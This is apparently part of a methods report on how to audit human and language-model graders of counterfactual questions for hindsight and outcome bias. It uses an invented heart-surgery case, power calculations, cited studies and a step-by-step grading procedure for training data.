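In the hindsight test, a mark from 1 to 5 can't be compared with a change in probability. So after marking the reply, graders also write down the probability that a perfect reply would have given for the man being alive a year later without the operation. Let $\bar p_{\text{shown}}$ and $\bar p_{\text{hidden}}$ be the two groups' average answers. With the invented frailty figures, the right answers are 69% and 88%, so the measure is

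$$B = (\bar p_{\text{shown}} - \bar p_{\text{hidden}}) - (69 - 88).$$

A negative $B$ means that graders who knew of the death moved too far towards "he would have died anyway."

Subtracting the justified update matters because outcomes can be very informative. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tested whether AI models could find the command that would have succeeded in an event that had just happened, such as the heading that would have brought a boat to its mooring in the current it met. A model that used the observed outcome succeeded in 35% to 69% of events, while an "oracle" planner without the outcome succeeded in 14% to 23%. What the model learned from an outcome did not help with later events that had independent disturbances, just as a death from an unrelated allergy would not be evidence about the patient's heart.

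For the outcome test, graders mark a reply that says operating was the better bet at an 8% risk of death. The case file should contain the physician's full reasoning and the records behind the 8%, so that a death is no evidence that the physician was careless or the figure was wrong. Unbiased graders would give the same average mark whether the patient lived or died. A third group that is not told the result would show whether success raises marks or failure lowers them.

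In the exceptionality test, graders read a file in which both roads are equally dangerous. They choose between a reply that Mr. Jones would have survived if he had taken "the other road", a phrase that fits both versions of the story, and a reply that points to the drugged driver.

The intuition test compares questions that have intuitive answers with questions that have surprising ones, so every grader can answer both kinds. Each question comes with an accurate and an inaccurate reply of similar length and confidence. To sort the questions, the auditor first asks a separate group to predict the answers without seeing any reply. This is better than using one person's sense of what is surprising, as He did in his study of policies. The predictions also show how much the replies help. If 25% of that group predict the right answer but 58% of graders choose the accurate reply, many graders have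 learned something from reading.

### Why no grader should see both versions

A grader who has read that the man died can't unlearn it, and the students in Fischhoff's study could not ignore an outcome even when he asked them to. Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem, because a grader who first writes 85% without knowing the outcome will remember that number after learning of the death and may stay close to it to look consistent.

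Outcome bias also shrank when Kneer and Skoczeń showed each participant both farmers. An auditor who used this design would underestimate the bias in ordinary grading, where a grader sees only the outcome that happened.

Giving each version of a case to different people takes more graders, but the auditor can use the same people for several cases. With 12 cases, each grader could read six with a good outcome and six with a bad one, randomly mixed, and never see the same case twice. The auditor should scatter the test cases among ordinary work so that graders don't notice the pattern.

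The auditor should randomise individual graders, not whole teams, because people who share a supervisor or a shift tend to grade alike. If whole teams of ten see the same version and teammates' answers have a correlation of 0.1, 98 graders provide only as much information as 52 independent ones.

### How many graders the audit needs

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To detect an effect of size $d$, each group needs about

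$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

graders. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Effect to detect ($d$) | Where an effect of this size appeared | Graders per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | Outcome bias about the physician, Aiyer and colleagues | 13 |
| 0.60 | Hindsight bias, Chen and colleagues | 44 |
| 0.40 | Close to the average for hindsight bias in the 2004 meta-analysis | 98 |
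| 0.12 | Hindsight bias in Brazil, Seda and colleagues | 1,090 |

An effect less than a third as large takes eleven times as many graders to detect. If the true effect is 0.12, an auditor who hires 98 graders per group has about a 13% chance of detecting it. Even an effect that small matters to a developer, because training can amplify a slight bias that graders share.

The hindsight test needs more graders than the size of the raw shift suggests, because only the part beyond the justified update is bias. If graders' estimates fall by 24 points and 19 of those are justified, the test has to detect the remaining 5.

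### From raw marks to a verdict

Suppose 200 graders take part, with 100 randomly assigned to each version of each case. In the outcome test, they score the reply "operating was the better bet" from 1 to 5. All numbers in this audit are invented.

| | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mark 4 | Mark 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient recovered | 4 | 10 | 26 | 38 | 22 | 3.64 |
| Patient died | 9 | 18 | 31 | 29 | 13 | 3.19 |

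The averages differ by 0.45. The standard deviations, which measure the spread of the marks, are 1.06 and 1.15, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.06^2}{100} + \frac{1.15^2}{100}} \approx 0.16.$$

The estimated effect is $d = 0.41$, with a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) of 0.14 to 0.76, so the bias could be anything from slight to serious.

| Test | Results | Raw difference | Difference without bias | Bias (95% interval) | Verdict |
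|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | 60% if told of the death, 84% if not | −24 points | −19 points | −5 points (−10.1 to 0.1) | Unclear |
| Outcome bias | 3.64 if he recovered, 3.19 if he died | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 (0.14 to 0.76) | Present |
| Exceptionality effect | 46% name the road if unusual, 30% if routine | 16 points | 0 | 16 points (3 to 29) | Probable |
| Reliance on intuition | 84% accurate on intuitive items, 58% on counter-intuitive ones | 26 points | 0 | 26 points (10 to 42) | Present |

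An auditor who ignored the justified update would report a severe hindsight bias, because the raw shift of 24 points is about nine times its standard error. The 5 points left after subtracting the update could be chance, and detecting an effect that size reliably would take about 214 graders per group. The remainder also depends on the assumed figures. If frail men had a 50% chance of living out the year without surgery instead of 60%, the justified update would be about 25 points, and the graders' shift would be almost exactly right. A clearer test uses a death that carries no information about the alternative, such as the anaesthetic allergy, because any shift is then bias.

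Running four tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the graders had no biases, the chance of at least one positive result at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$. A simple correction is to count a result as positive only if $p$ is below 0.0125. The results on outcome bias and intuition meet this threshold (both have $p \approx 0.004$), but the exceptionality result does not ($p \approx 0.02$), so the auditor should repeat that test before acting on it.

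The interval for the intuition test is wide because the test has few questions. The 200 graders judged 12 intuitive and 12 counter-intuitive items, and accuracy varied across items with standard deviations of 12 and 24 points, respectively. Treating all 4,800 choices as independent would give an interval of only about 2.5 points either way, but that interval would apply to these 24 questions, not to others like them. Adding questions would narrow the wider interval much more than hiring more graders would. Some of the gap may also exist because the counter-intuitive items are harder for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar subject.

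Each of the other three tests also uses only one case. A result about one heart patient may not hold for floods or wars, so a proper audit needs perhaps a dozen cases per test.

### Changing the evidence to test the evaluator

A related design changes the evidence for an answer. Zhang and Li (2026) used it in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* to audit AI agents that analyse biological data and the evaluators that score them. For each of 18 questions about cells, they made one version of the data with harmless changes, one without the evidence for the answer, and one in which the evidence supported a different answer. They checked each edit by recalculating a statistic chosen in advance, so they knew which answer, if any, each version supported.

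A good evaluator should give about the same score after a harmless edit and stop giving credit for the old answer once the evidence for it is gone. It should also score an answer that follows reversed evidence ($r^+$) above one that doesn't ($r^-$). With $M$ for the evaluator's score, Zhang and Li measure this last ability by

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{flip}} = \Pr[M(r^+) > M(r^-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[M(r^+) = M(r^-)],$$

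where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what coin tosses would achieve. The benchmark's official score got 0.11 and two AI judges got 0.12 and 0.10, so answers that followed the new evidence lost nearly nine times in ten. This follows largely from the set-up, because the evaluators had the original answer key and did not know that the data had changed. When Zhang and Li told the AI judges to grade whether an answer was grounded in the data, both rose above 0.7.

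Without an answer key, human graders of counterfactual answers can grade by their own expectations. To test for this, an auditor could write two case files about a town that introduced a fine for late pickups at its daycare centres. Lateness rises compared with similar towns in one file and falls in the other. Each grader reads one file and chooses between a reply that predicts more lateness without the fine and a reply that predicts less. Graders who rely on intuition will choose the same reply whichever file they read, while those who use the evidence will choose the reply that fits their file. With forced choices, the flip AUC is the share of graders who choose the fitting reply. This test improves on the intuition test because it changes only the result and keeps the question the same.

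The town should be fictional, because a grader who knows the Israeli study would have good reason to distrust a file that contradicted it. Prior knowledge strongly affected Zhang and Li's agents. In ten tasks about genes, the agents followed reversed evidence 58% of the time when they could see the genes' names and 93% of the time when codes replaced the names.

Case files can also reveal information the auditor meant to hide. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered an edit from a file name left inside a compressed file. In the heart case, "would he still be alive?" reveals that the man died, and so does a mention of his widow. Audits of human graders also need harmless edits, such as changing the patient's name or the order of the facts, to show how much grades vary when nothing relevant has changed. Zhang and Li's agents gave the same answer 98% of the time after such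 edits, the same rate as when they repeated the task on unchanged data.

### Questions with answers established independently

The outcome and exceptionality tests don't need an answer key, because the auditor only has to know that an unbiased group would treat the two versions alike. Measuring accuracy requires correct answers from a source other than graders' opinions.

Such questions are scarce. The 40 policies in He's study yielded only eight counter-intuitive items that asked for more than a yes or no. Even questions written to have a definite answer may not have one. Zhang and Li started with 193 questions from an existing benchmark and found only 22 that could be answered by computing a statistic from the data supplied. For four of those 22, the data did not support the benchmark's official answer.

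The answers to some historical questions are in closed archives. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes "retrodiction tournaments", in which organisers ask historians to predict what newly released documents show before seeing them. This avoids hindsight bias because participants don't know the answer. The paper mentions a historian who concluded that the quarrel over Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ended in 1940, but archives later showed that it caused tension for decades.

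These answers concern what happened, not what would have happened, but many counterfactual replies depend on such facts. A reply about a hypothetical American air strike on Cuba in 1962 may include a claim about Soviet commanders' orders that a document could prove wrong. An auditor could test whether graders notice such errors.

Questions with known answers probably differ from the ones users ask. Researchers can run a trial of a fine or a drug but not of a war or one patient's operation. Well-established answers are also easier to find in books, so graders and AI systems may already know them. The Claude models that Zhang and Li tested answered 83% of the cell questions correctly without seeing any data.

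The share of counter-intuitive questions may also differ between the audit and real use. In the audit, graders chose the accurate reply 58% of the time on counter-intuitive questions and 84% of the time on the others. At those rates, they would choose it 77.5% of the time if a quarter of users' questions were counter-intuitive, and 71% of the time if half were. The auditor can't measure the share among users' questions without knowing the answers to them.

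### Replaying simulated worlds

An auditor can produce as many known answers as needed by rerunning a computer simulation with one thing changed. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used this idea in its FOCUS programme. After an intelligence failure, reviewers often conclude that analysts would have avoided it by working differently, and agencies turn these conclusions into rules. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, little research had measured whether they are accurate. Since nobody can rerun history, hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations, according to IARPA's later summary.

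Published claims about how well people answer counterfactual questions are favourable but vague. IARPA states that FOCUS helped analysts answer them correctly. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) reports that research on counterfactual forecasts in simulated worlds has reinforced an earlier finding that top forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Neither source gives figures. Tetlock was also a competitor, since Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that he, Barbara Mellers and some of the best forecasters from an earlier tournament entered a team in IARPA's counterfactual contest. A finding about top forecasters is also weak evidence about ordinary graders.

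Scoblic and colleagues concede that there is no "gold standard" for judging counterfactuals about real history. They estimated how much a different past would change experts' views of the present and future. For example, they estimated that the experts most worried about China would put the chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years at 39%, or at 32% if Taiwan had prepared its defences better. This method checks whether beliefs are consistent with each other, but it can't show whether they are correct.

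*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities and fight. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict later turns. For "what if" questions, the program copies the saved game, changes something, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and plays on. Forecasters can then get a score for the changed game as well as the original.

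The only human results so far come from ten people who answered 24 ordinary forecasting questions, not counterfactual ones. Their average forecast scored about as well as giving every option equal probability. Lee and colleagues treat this as a check that people can do the task, not as a measure of human ability.

Such games would make the hindsight test much simpler. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same starting point many times with different random events and scoring forecasts against how often each result occurs. If a civilisation wins a war in 70% of 200 replays, its true chance is within about 6 points of that. An auditor could tell half the graders how the original game ended and compare both groups' estimates with the replays, without having to work out how much the ending should have changed the estimates. If the graders who knew the ending were further off on average, then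 knowing it made them less accurate.

The replays are only as informative as the simulation. Lee and colleagues warn that Freeciv is simplified and that its computer-controlled civilisations follow fixed rules, so skill in the game may not transfer to a world of opponents who adapt. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* cites work showing that small disturbances can make counterfactual predictions unstable. An auditor can test for this by rerunning the simulation from slightly different starting points, then drop questions whose answers vary widely. Graders may also feel less about an invented kingdom than about a man who died on an operating table, so those who do well on questions about the game could still be biased about the patient.

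## Which changes to the grading procedure reduce the biases

Warning graders about a bias does little to reduce it. Fischhoff's readers barely changed their estimates when he told them to answer as if they did not know the ending. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites experiments in which people still couldn't simulate ignorance when researchers told them to overcome the problem or paid them to succeed. Graders who know about hindsight bias still can't tell how far it has moved their estimates, so they don't know how much to correct them. Changing what graders see and what they have to write down works better than warning them.

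### Writing down an estimate before learning the outcome

Before learning that the heart patient died, a grader can read his chart as it stood on the morning of the operation and write down the probability that he would be alive in a year on drugs alone. After learning of the death, they may revise the number if they give a reason. Some forensic laboratories similarly have examiners record the features of a fingerprint from the crime scene before looking at the suspect's.

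A written estimate protects against faulty memory. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people misremembered their own forecasts about Nixon's trips, a mistake a grader can't make with the number on the page. The developer can also see how much each grader's estimate changed. If three graders start at 88% and end at 84%, 69% and 45%, the first has hardly used the death as evidence, and the last has lowered the estimate much more than the figures support.

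The written estimate doesn't ensure a good revision, though. Graders may keep their first number to look consistent, or give the death too little weight, as the students in Rehder and colleagues' study probably would have. Asking for a reason may not help either, because anyone who knows the outcome can think of an explanation for it, and people tend to keep believing their explanations. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people explained data suggesting that risk-taking makes firefighters better, or worse, at their job. They still believed the claim they had explained after learning that the data were fake.

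It is safer to ask how strong the evidence is than to ask for a new estimate. The grader answers one question about the death: how much likelier was it if his heart was weaker than the chart suggested? With the invented frailty figures, the answer is 12. The odds that he was frail start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the rest is multiplication:

$$0.25 \times 12 = 3,$$

which is the same 75% chance of frailty as before and leads to the same 69%. If the surgeon's report blames an unrelated allergy, the answer is 1 and the estimate stays at 88%.

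This method takes longer because graders read each case in two stages and someone has to cut the file off at the right point. The first stage has to ask for a forecast, such as how likely this man is to be alive in a year if he keeps using drugs, because "would he still be alive?" reveals that he died. If the team asks this only about men who died, graders will soon learn to expect a death, so the batch should also include men who recovered.

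### Hiding the outcome, or giving it to someone else

In American federal courts, a judge can limit what jurors know about the outcome by ordering a split trial, in which the jury decides whether the defendant was careless before it hears about the injuries. This brings jurors closer to the people in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment who had only the information the city had when it made its decision. Jurors can still infer from the lawsuit that harm occurred, so a split trial only partly hides the outcome.

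Expert reviewers can be blinded more thoroughly. In the lawsuit over the missed tumour, someone could have mixed the old image into a stack of ordinary ones and asked several radiologists to read them all, without saying which patient was suing. The stack should contain cancers at about the usual rate, because radiologists who expect to find cancer will look harder than they would on a normal working day.

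Blinded reading can help answer a counterfactual question. In Lehner and Yeo's example, reviewers ask whether the radiologist would have caught a missed cancer without the AI system. If colleagues of similar skill read all 40 of her missed cases without the AI, the share they catch estimates the chance that she would have caught it, and none of them has to imagine what she would have done.

For the heart patient, hiding the outcome helps with some parts of a reply and hurts with others.

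| Claim in the AI system's reply | What its grader should see | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Operating was a reasonable risk at 8%" | The chart up to the operation and the records behind the 8% | The death doesn't change the odds the physician faced |
| "He would probably have been alive a year later on drugs" | The chart first, then the death | The death is evidence about his heart |
| "He died of heart failure during the operation" | The full record | The claim is about what happened |
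| "Mr. Jones would have got home safely on the other road" | The accident, but not which road he usually took | His habits have no bearing on the risk |

The last row applies the same idea to the exceptionality effect. A grader who doesn't know which road was unusual can't prefer a reply because it restores the usual one. No experiment described so far has tested this on graders, but a developer could check it by repeating the audit of Mr. Jones's case without indicating which road was unusual.

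When a reply is divided among graders, the team has to edit each passage before a blind grader reads it, because replies often mention the outcome in passing, as in "his death suggests a weak heart". Someone also has to read the whole reply to catch contradictions that a grader who sees only one part will miss, such as putting the physician's risk at 8% in one paragraph and 30% in another.

### Asking how things could have gone otherwise

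Graders who know the outcome can also consider alternatives to it. Slovic and Fischhoff tried this in 1977 with people who had learned the results of scientific studies. According to Munnich and colleagues, having to explain how a study could have had the opposite result reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Those who learned the "correct" diagnosis showed hindsight bias less often if they also had to write one reason in favour of each of the three.

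There is less evidence for this method than for the bias. The one replication of Slovic and Fischhoff's paper that FORRT lists confirmed the bias, but the entry doesn't mention the method.

Munnich and colleagues found the remedy by accident. They gave 112 online workers, and then 166 psychology students, short descriptions of four studies on topics such as television and children's language. One group did not learn the results, another did, and a third also read an explanation of them. All three groups then explained how each study could have come out differently. Knowing the results made little difference. The only significant effect on how likely people thought a result was to recur was for one of the four studies, among the students.

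Munnich and colleagues suggest that explaining an alternative may have removed the bias. Their experiments can't show this, because every participant explained one. The groups were also small. With about 37 people in each, a test on one study would miss an average-sized hindsight effect about 60% of the time, and a test on the students would miss one about 45% of the time.

Asking for more reasons can backfire. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker about the war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had to list two thoughts about an alternative ending considered it more likely, while people who had to list ten considered it less likely. Two thoughts come easily, but people searching for a ninth or tenth start to feel that the alternative must be far-fetched. The alternative should also be easy to picture. In a 2004 study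 by Edward Hirt and colleagues, imagining a different basketball team winning its division made people's forecasts less biased if the team was strong, but only among people who enjoy thinking hard.

For the heart patient, graders should write one reason why he might have lived out the year on drugs and one reason why he might not, since asking for only one would push every grader in the same direction. They should do this before reading the AI system's reply, because someone else's explanation can make an outcome seem more obvious. In a 1995 study by Wong, which Munnich and colleagues cite, people called results about teaching methods more obvious when an explanation came with them, whether or not the results were true. The effect isn't certain, since the students who read explanations in Munnich and colleagues' own second experiment were, if anything, more surprised.

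Giving reasons for alternative outcomes can also inflate their probabilities. The experts in Tetlock and Lebow's study assigned more probability to alternatives as they described them in more detail, until their estimates added up to more than 100%. Graders can correct this by listing every possible outcome and rescaling the probabilities to total 100%. For example, a hypothetical expert who gave 75% to peace and a total of 40% to three kinds of violence would divide both figures by 1.15, which gives about 65% and 35%.

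Rescaling probability estimates so that they add up to 100% has reduced language models' errors. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked four models, in separate requests, how likely each of three options was, when exactly one had to be true. Rescaling the three answers reduced the average error from 8.4 points to 7.0. But rescaling shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so it doesn't show which one was too high.

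### Grading the steps instead of the conclusion

A grader who can't check whether a counterfactual claim is true can still check the reasoning behind a reply. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench, a set of what-if questions, for this purpose. They collected 611 questions from sites such as Quora and an alternative history forum, and kept 220 after review. About half concern science and technology, a third concern history and society, and the rest are a mixture.

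To grade each reply, a language model, GPT-5.4, first splits the text into separate claims and draws an arrow wherever the reply presents one claim as a cause, condition or result of another. For each causal arrow, it then answers yes or no to whether the reply itself states the link. It is told to answer no by default and to reject links that a reader could only fill in from common knowledge. The process score is the share of links that pass, and the final score is the average of that share and the marks on the question's own criteria.

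The best of the six models, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100. Among replies that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported link. This fault appeared in 49% to 70% of those replies, depending on the model, and 15% to 39% drifted from the premise of the question.

Several checks suggest that this method resists things that might sway a hurried reader. Replies that only restated the question scored 6 out of 100. Instructing GPT-5.5 to write longer or shorter replies hardly changed its score. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the six models ranked in the same order. People agreed with one another about as closely on the process score (0.92) as on the final score (0.94). The automatic judge agreed with people less closely on the process score (0.81), and human auditors found that 8% to 11% of the arrows it drew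 were wrong.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a reply can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a reply says, "His heart was failing, so drugs could not have helped him. Because drugs could not have helped, he would have died within the year." Both steps are explicit, so it could get a perfect process score. But even if the man was certainly frail, he had a 60% chance of surviving the year. A more accurate reply that left one step unstated would score lower.

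A developer can fix part of this by adding a question about each link: how often does it hold, and what is the evidence? A grader can check "frail men are more likely to die in surgery" against hospital records without knowing whether this man died, so the outcome has less chance to influence the answer. The team should also multiply the links instead of judging the chain by how convincing each one sounds. If a conclusion needs five steps in a row, and each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain holds only

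$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

of the time.

Graders who grade the steps can still accept a wrong step that everyone believes. "A fine makes lateness expensive, so parents avoid it" is explicit and sensible, but it is false of the Israeli daycare centres. Graders have to look up the study to catch the error. The method also takes a lot of work, because someone has to write criteria for every question before grading starts.

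### Language models as graders

Language models read faster than people, but they also show cognitive biases. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models on 30 biases using invented management decisions, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

Jhang ran a preregistered test of hindsight bias on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible sequels. In one condition, the model estimated in advance how likely a sequel was. In a second, it learned that the sequel had happened and was told to set that aside and estimate "from the situation alone". In a third, it got the same information and question, but no instruction to set anything aside.

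When models knew the outcome but were instructed to set it aside, their estimates fell slightly below their forecasts in all four set-ups in which Jhang tested this. Jhang had expected the estimates to rise, as people's do. Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates were 1.9 points below its forecasts at low reasoning effort and 4.0 points below at high effort. Without the instruction, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini at high effort, which still left Gemini about 3 points below its forecasts.

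These differences are small. Jhang had decided in advance that anything under 5 points would be too small to matter much, and Fischhoff's readers moved by 10.8. The fall below the forecasts is also a weaker finding than a preregistered result, because the planned test looked only for a rise. The preprint has a single author, and its low-stakes situations come from a public data set that the models may have seen in training. The models also did not grade anything. Jhang cites another 2026 study, by Misaki Matsuura and colleagues, in which models that compared clinical timelines did shift as hindsight bias predicts. A developer who wants a model to grade medical cases should therefore run the hindsight test on it with such cases.

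The way the developer asks for a number can affect the answer more than the outcome does. Jhang gave four other models problems that, like the heart calculation, require combining a starting probability with new evidence. Their direct answers were wrong by 5.1 points on average. Asking for several estimates with a weight for each raised the error to 10.5 points, and asking for the arithmetic step by step lowered it to 0.8. A model can reliably do the multiplication in the heart case if it has the right figures and is asked to show its working.

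Christian and Mazor compared telling a model to ignore information with withholding that information. They wrote 65 cases that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each case had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a redacted version that mentioned neither. They measured how far, in log-odds, a model's answer to the full case was from its answer to the redacted one. A distance of 1.34 changes the odds of a "yes" by a factor of nearly 4, and a distance of 3.85 by a factor of 47.

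| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full case | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The full case, with an instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| The full case, with an instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The full case, with an instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full case and a redacted copy, with an instruction to use only the copy | 3.81 | 7.25 |

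The instructions reduced some of the models' consistent preferences for one group over another. But every instruction moved the answers further from the models' blind answers, the ones they gave when they didn't know the information. Asking them to imagine not knowing it moved the answers furthest. Christian and Mazor also had a fresh copy of the model answer the redacted case, and showed that answer to the model that had read the full case, which usually adopted it. Its responses were then closer to the blind answers than with no instruction, and no significant preference for any group remained.

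A similar test used 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning, in which the user was one of the parties. GPT-4.1 accepted the blind copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. The developer should therefore record the blind copy's answer and not let an informed model overrule it. The models also made mistakes when they wrote the redacted cases themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left a gendered pronoun in a third of its requests. A model that summarises the heart patient's chart could also leave in a mention of his widow, so someone should check the file.

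Outcomes differ from race and gender because they can be evidence for the claim being graded. The right decision about a loan is the one a judge would make without knowing the applicant's race or gender, but a model that doesn't know the patient died lacks evidence about how he would have fared in a year without surgery. A developer can use a copy of the model that doesn't know the outcome to assess whether operating was a reasonable risk. For the counterfactual claim, the copy's answer is only a starting estimate, which still has to be adjusted for the death.

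Hiding the outcome from a model also works only if the outcome isn't in its training data. It can work for an unknown patient but not for the Cuban missile crisis. Jhang cites a 2026 paper, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which found limits to how well models can forecast events from before the end of their training when told to act as if the result were unknown. Christian and Mazor's models are old by now, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

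### One procedure for the heart patient

Suppose the man's daughter asks an AI system whether he would have been alive a year later without the operation, and the developer wants to grade four replies. The procedure below combines the methods that have some evidence behind them.

1. **Settle the question.** Someone writes down that "without the operation" means treatment with drugs, that the period is one year, and that the daughter wants an answer that takes the death into account. They also state the assumption that, among equally frail men, the two risks are independent.
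2. **Prepare two files.** One contains the chart up to the morning of the operation. The other adds the surgeon's report. Someone who will not grade the case checks the first file for clues such as the widow.
3. **Get the starting figures.** Three graders read the first file, mixed in with the files of men who recovered. Each writes one reason why the man might live out the year on drugs and one reason why he might not. They then use hospital records to estimate that 20% of men with such charts are frail, and that 60% of frail men and 95% of the others survive a year on drugs. This gives 88%. The same graders mark the claim that operating was a reasonable risk.
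4. **Weigh the death.** Another grader reads the surgeon's report and estimates how much likelier this death was in a frail man. The answer is 12.
5. **Do the arithmetic.** A program combines the figures and gets 69%.
6. **Read the replies.** A grader who hasn't seen the 69% writes down the probability that each reply conveys, since one reader may take "very probably" to mean 80% and another 95%. The same grader checks each causal step against the records.
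7. **Score the replies.** The penalty for each reply is the square of its distance from 0.69.

Squaring the distance is useful because a system then expects its best score when it reports the probability it believes. If 69 out of 100 such men would have lived, a system that gave the same probability for all of them and was penalized by the squared error each time would lose the fewest points by saying 69%. Saying some other probability $q$ would add $(q - 0.69)^2$ to the loss per man, on average.

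| Reply | Probability it conveys | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| He would probably have lived, though his death suggests a weaker heart than most | 70% | 0.000 |
| He had the same chance as other men with his diagnosis | 88% | 0.036 |
| The operation killed him, and he would certainly have lived | 100% | 0.096 |
| He would have died anyway | 20% | 0.240 |

The 69% estimate is uncertain. It would be 61% if only half of frail men survived a year on drugs, and 74% if the death were only 6 times more likely in a frail man. The team should treat replies with estimates in that range as tied, because a preference between 65% and 72% would only add noise to a reward model's training data. The four replies in the table rank in the same order for any value in the range.

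This takes at least five graders and two files, while ordinary grading takes one person and one reading. At ten minutes per reading, 1,000 cases would take about 830 hours instead of 170. But much of the work only has to be done once per question. Once the team has the 69%, it can score every reply the system writes to that question during training against it, and graders only have to say what probability each reply conveys and check its steps. Tone should get a separate mark, so that graders don't rate a reply as accurate because it is kind to the daughter.

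The procedure can't correct errors that are already in the records. Men who refuse surgery often feel better than those who accept it, so hospital records of men on drugs may make drugs look safer than they are. If the true survival rates for men like this patient were 45% for the frail and 90% for the others, the right answer would be 56%, and all three graders would have been wrong. Figures from trials that assigned men to surgery or drugs at random would avoid this problem.
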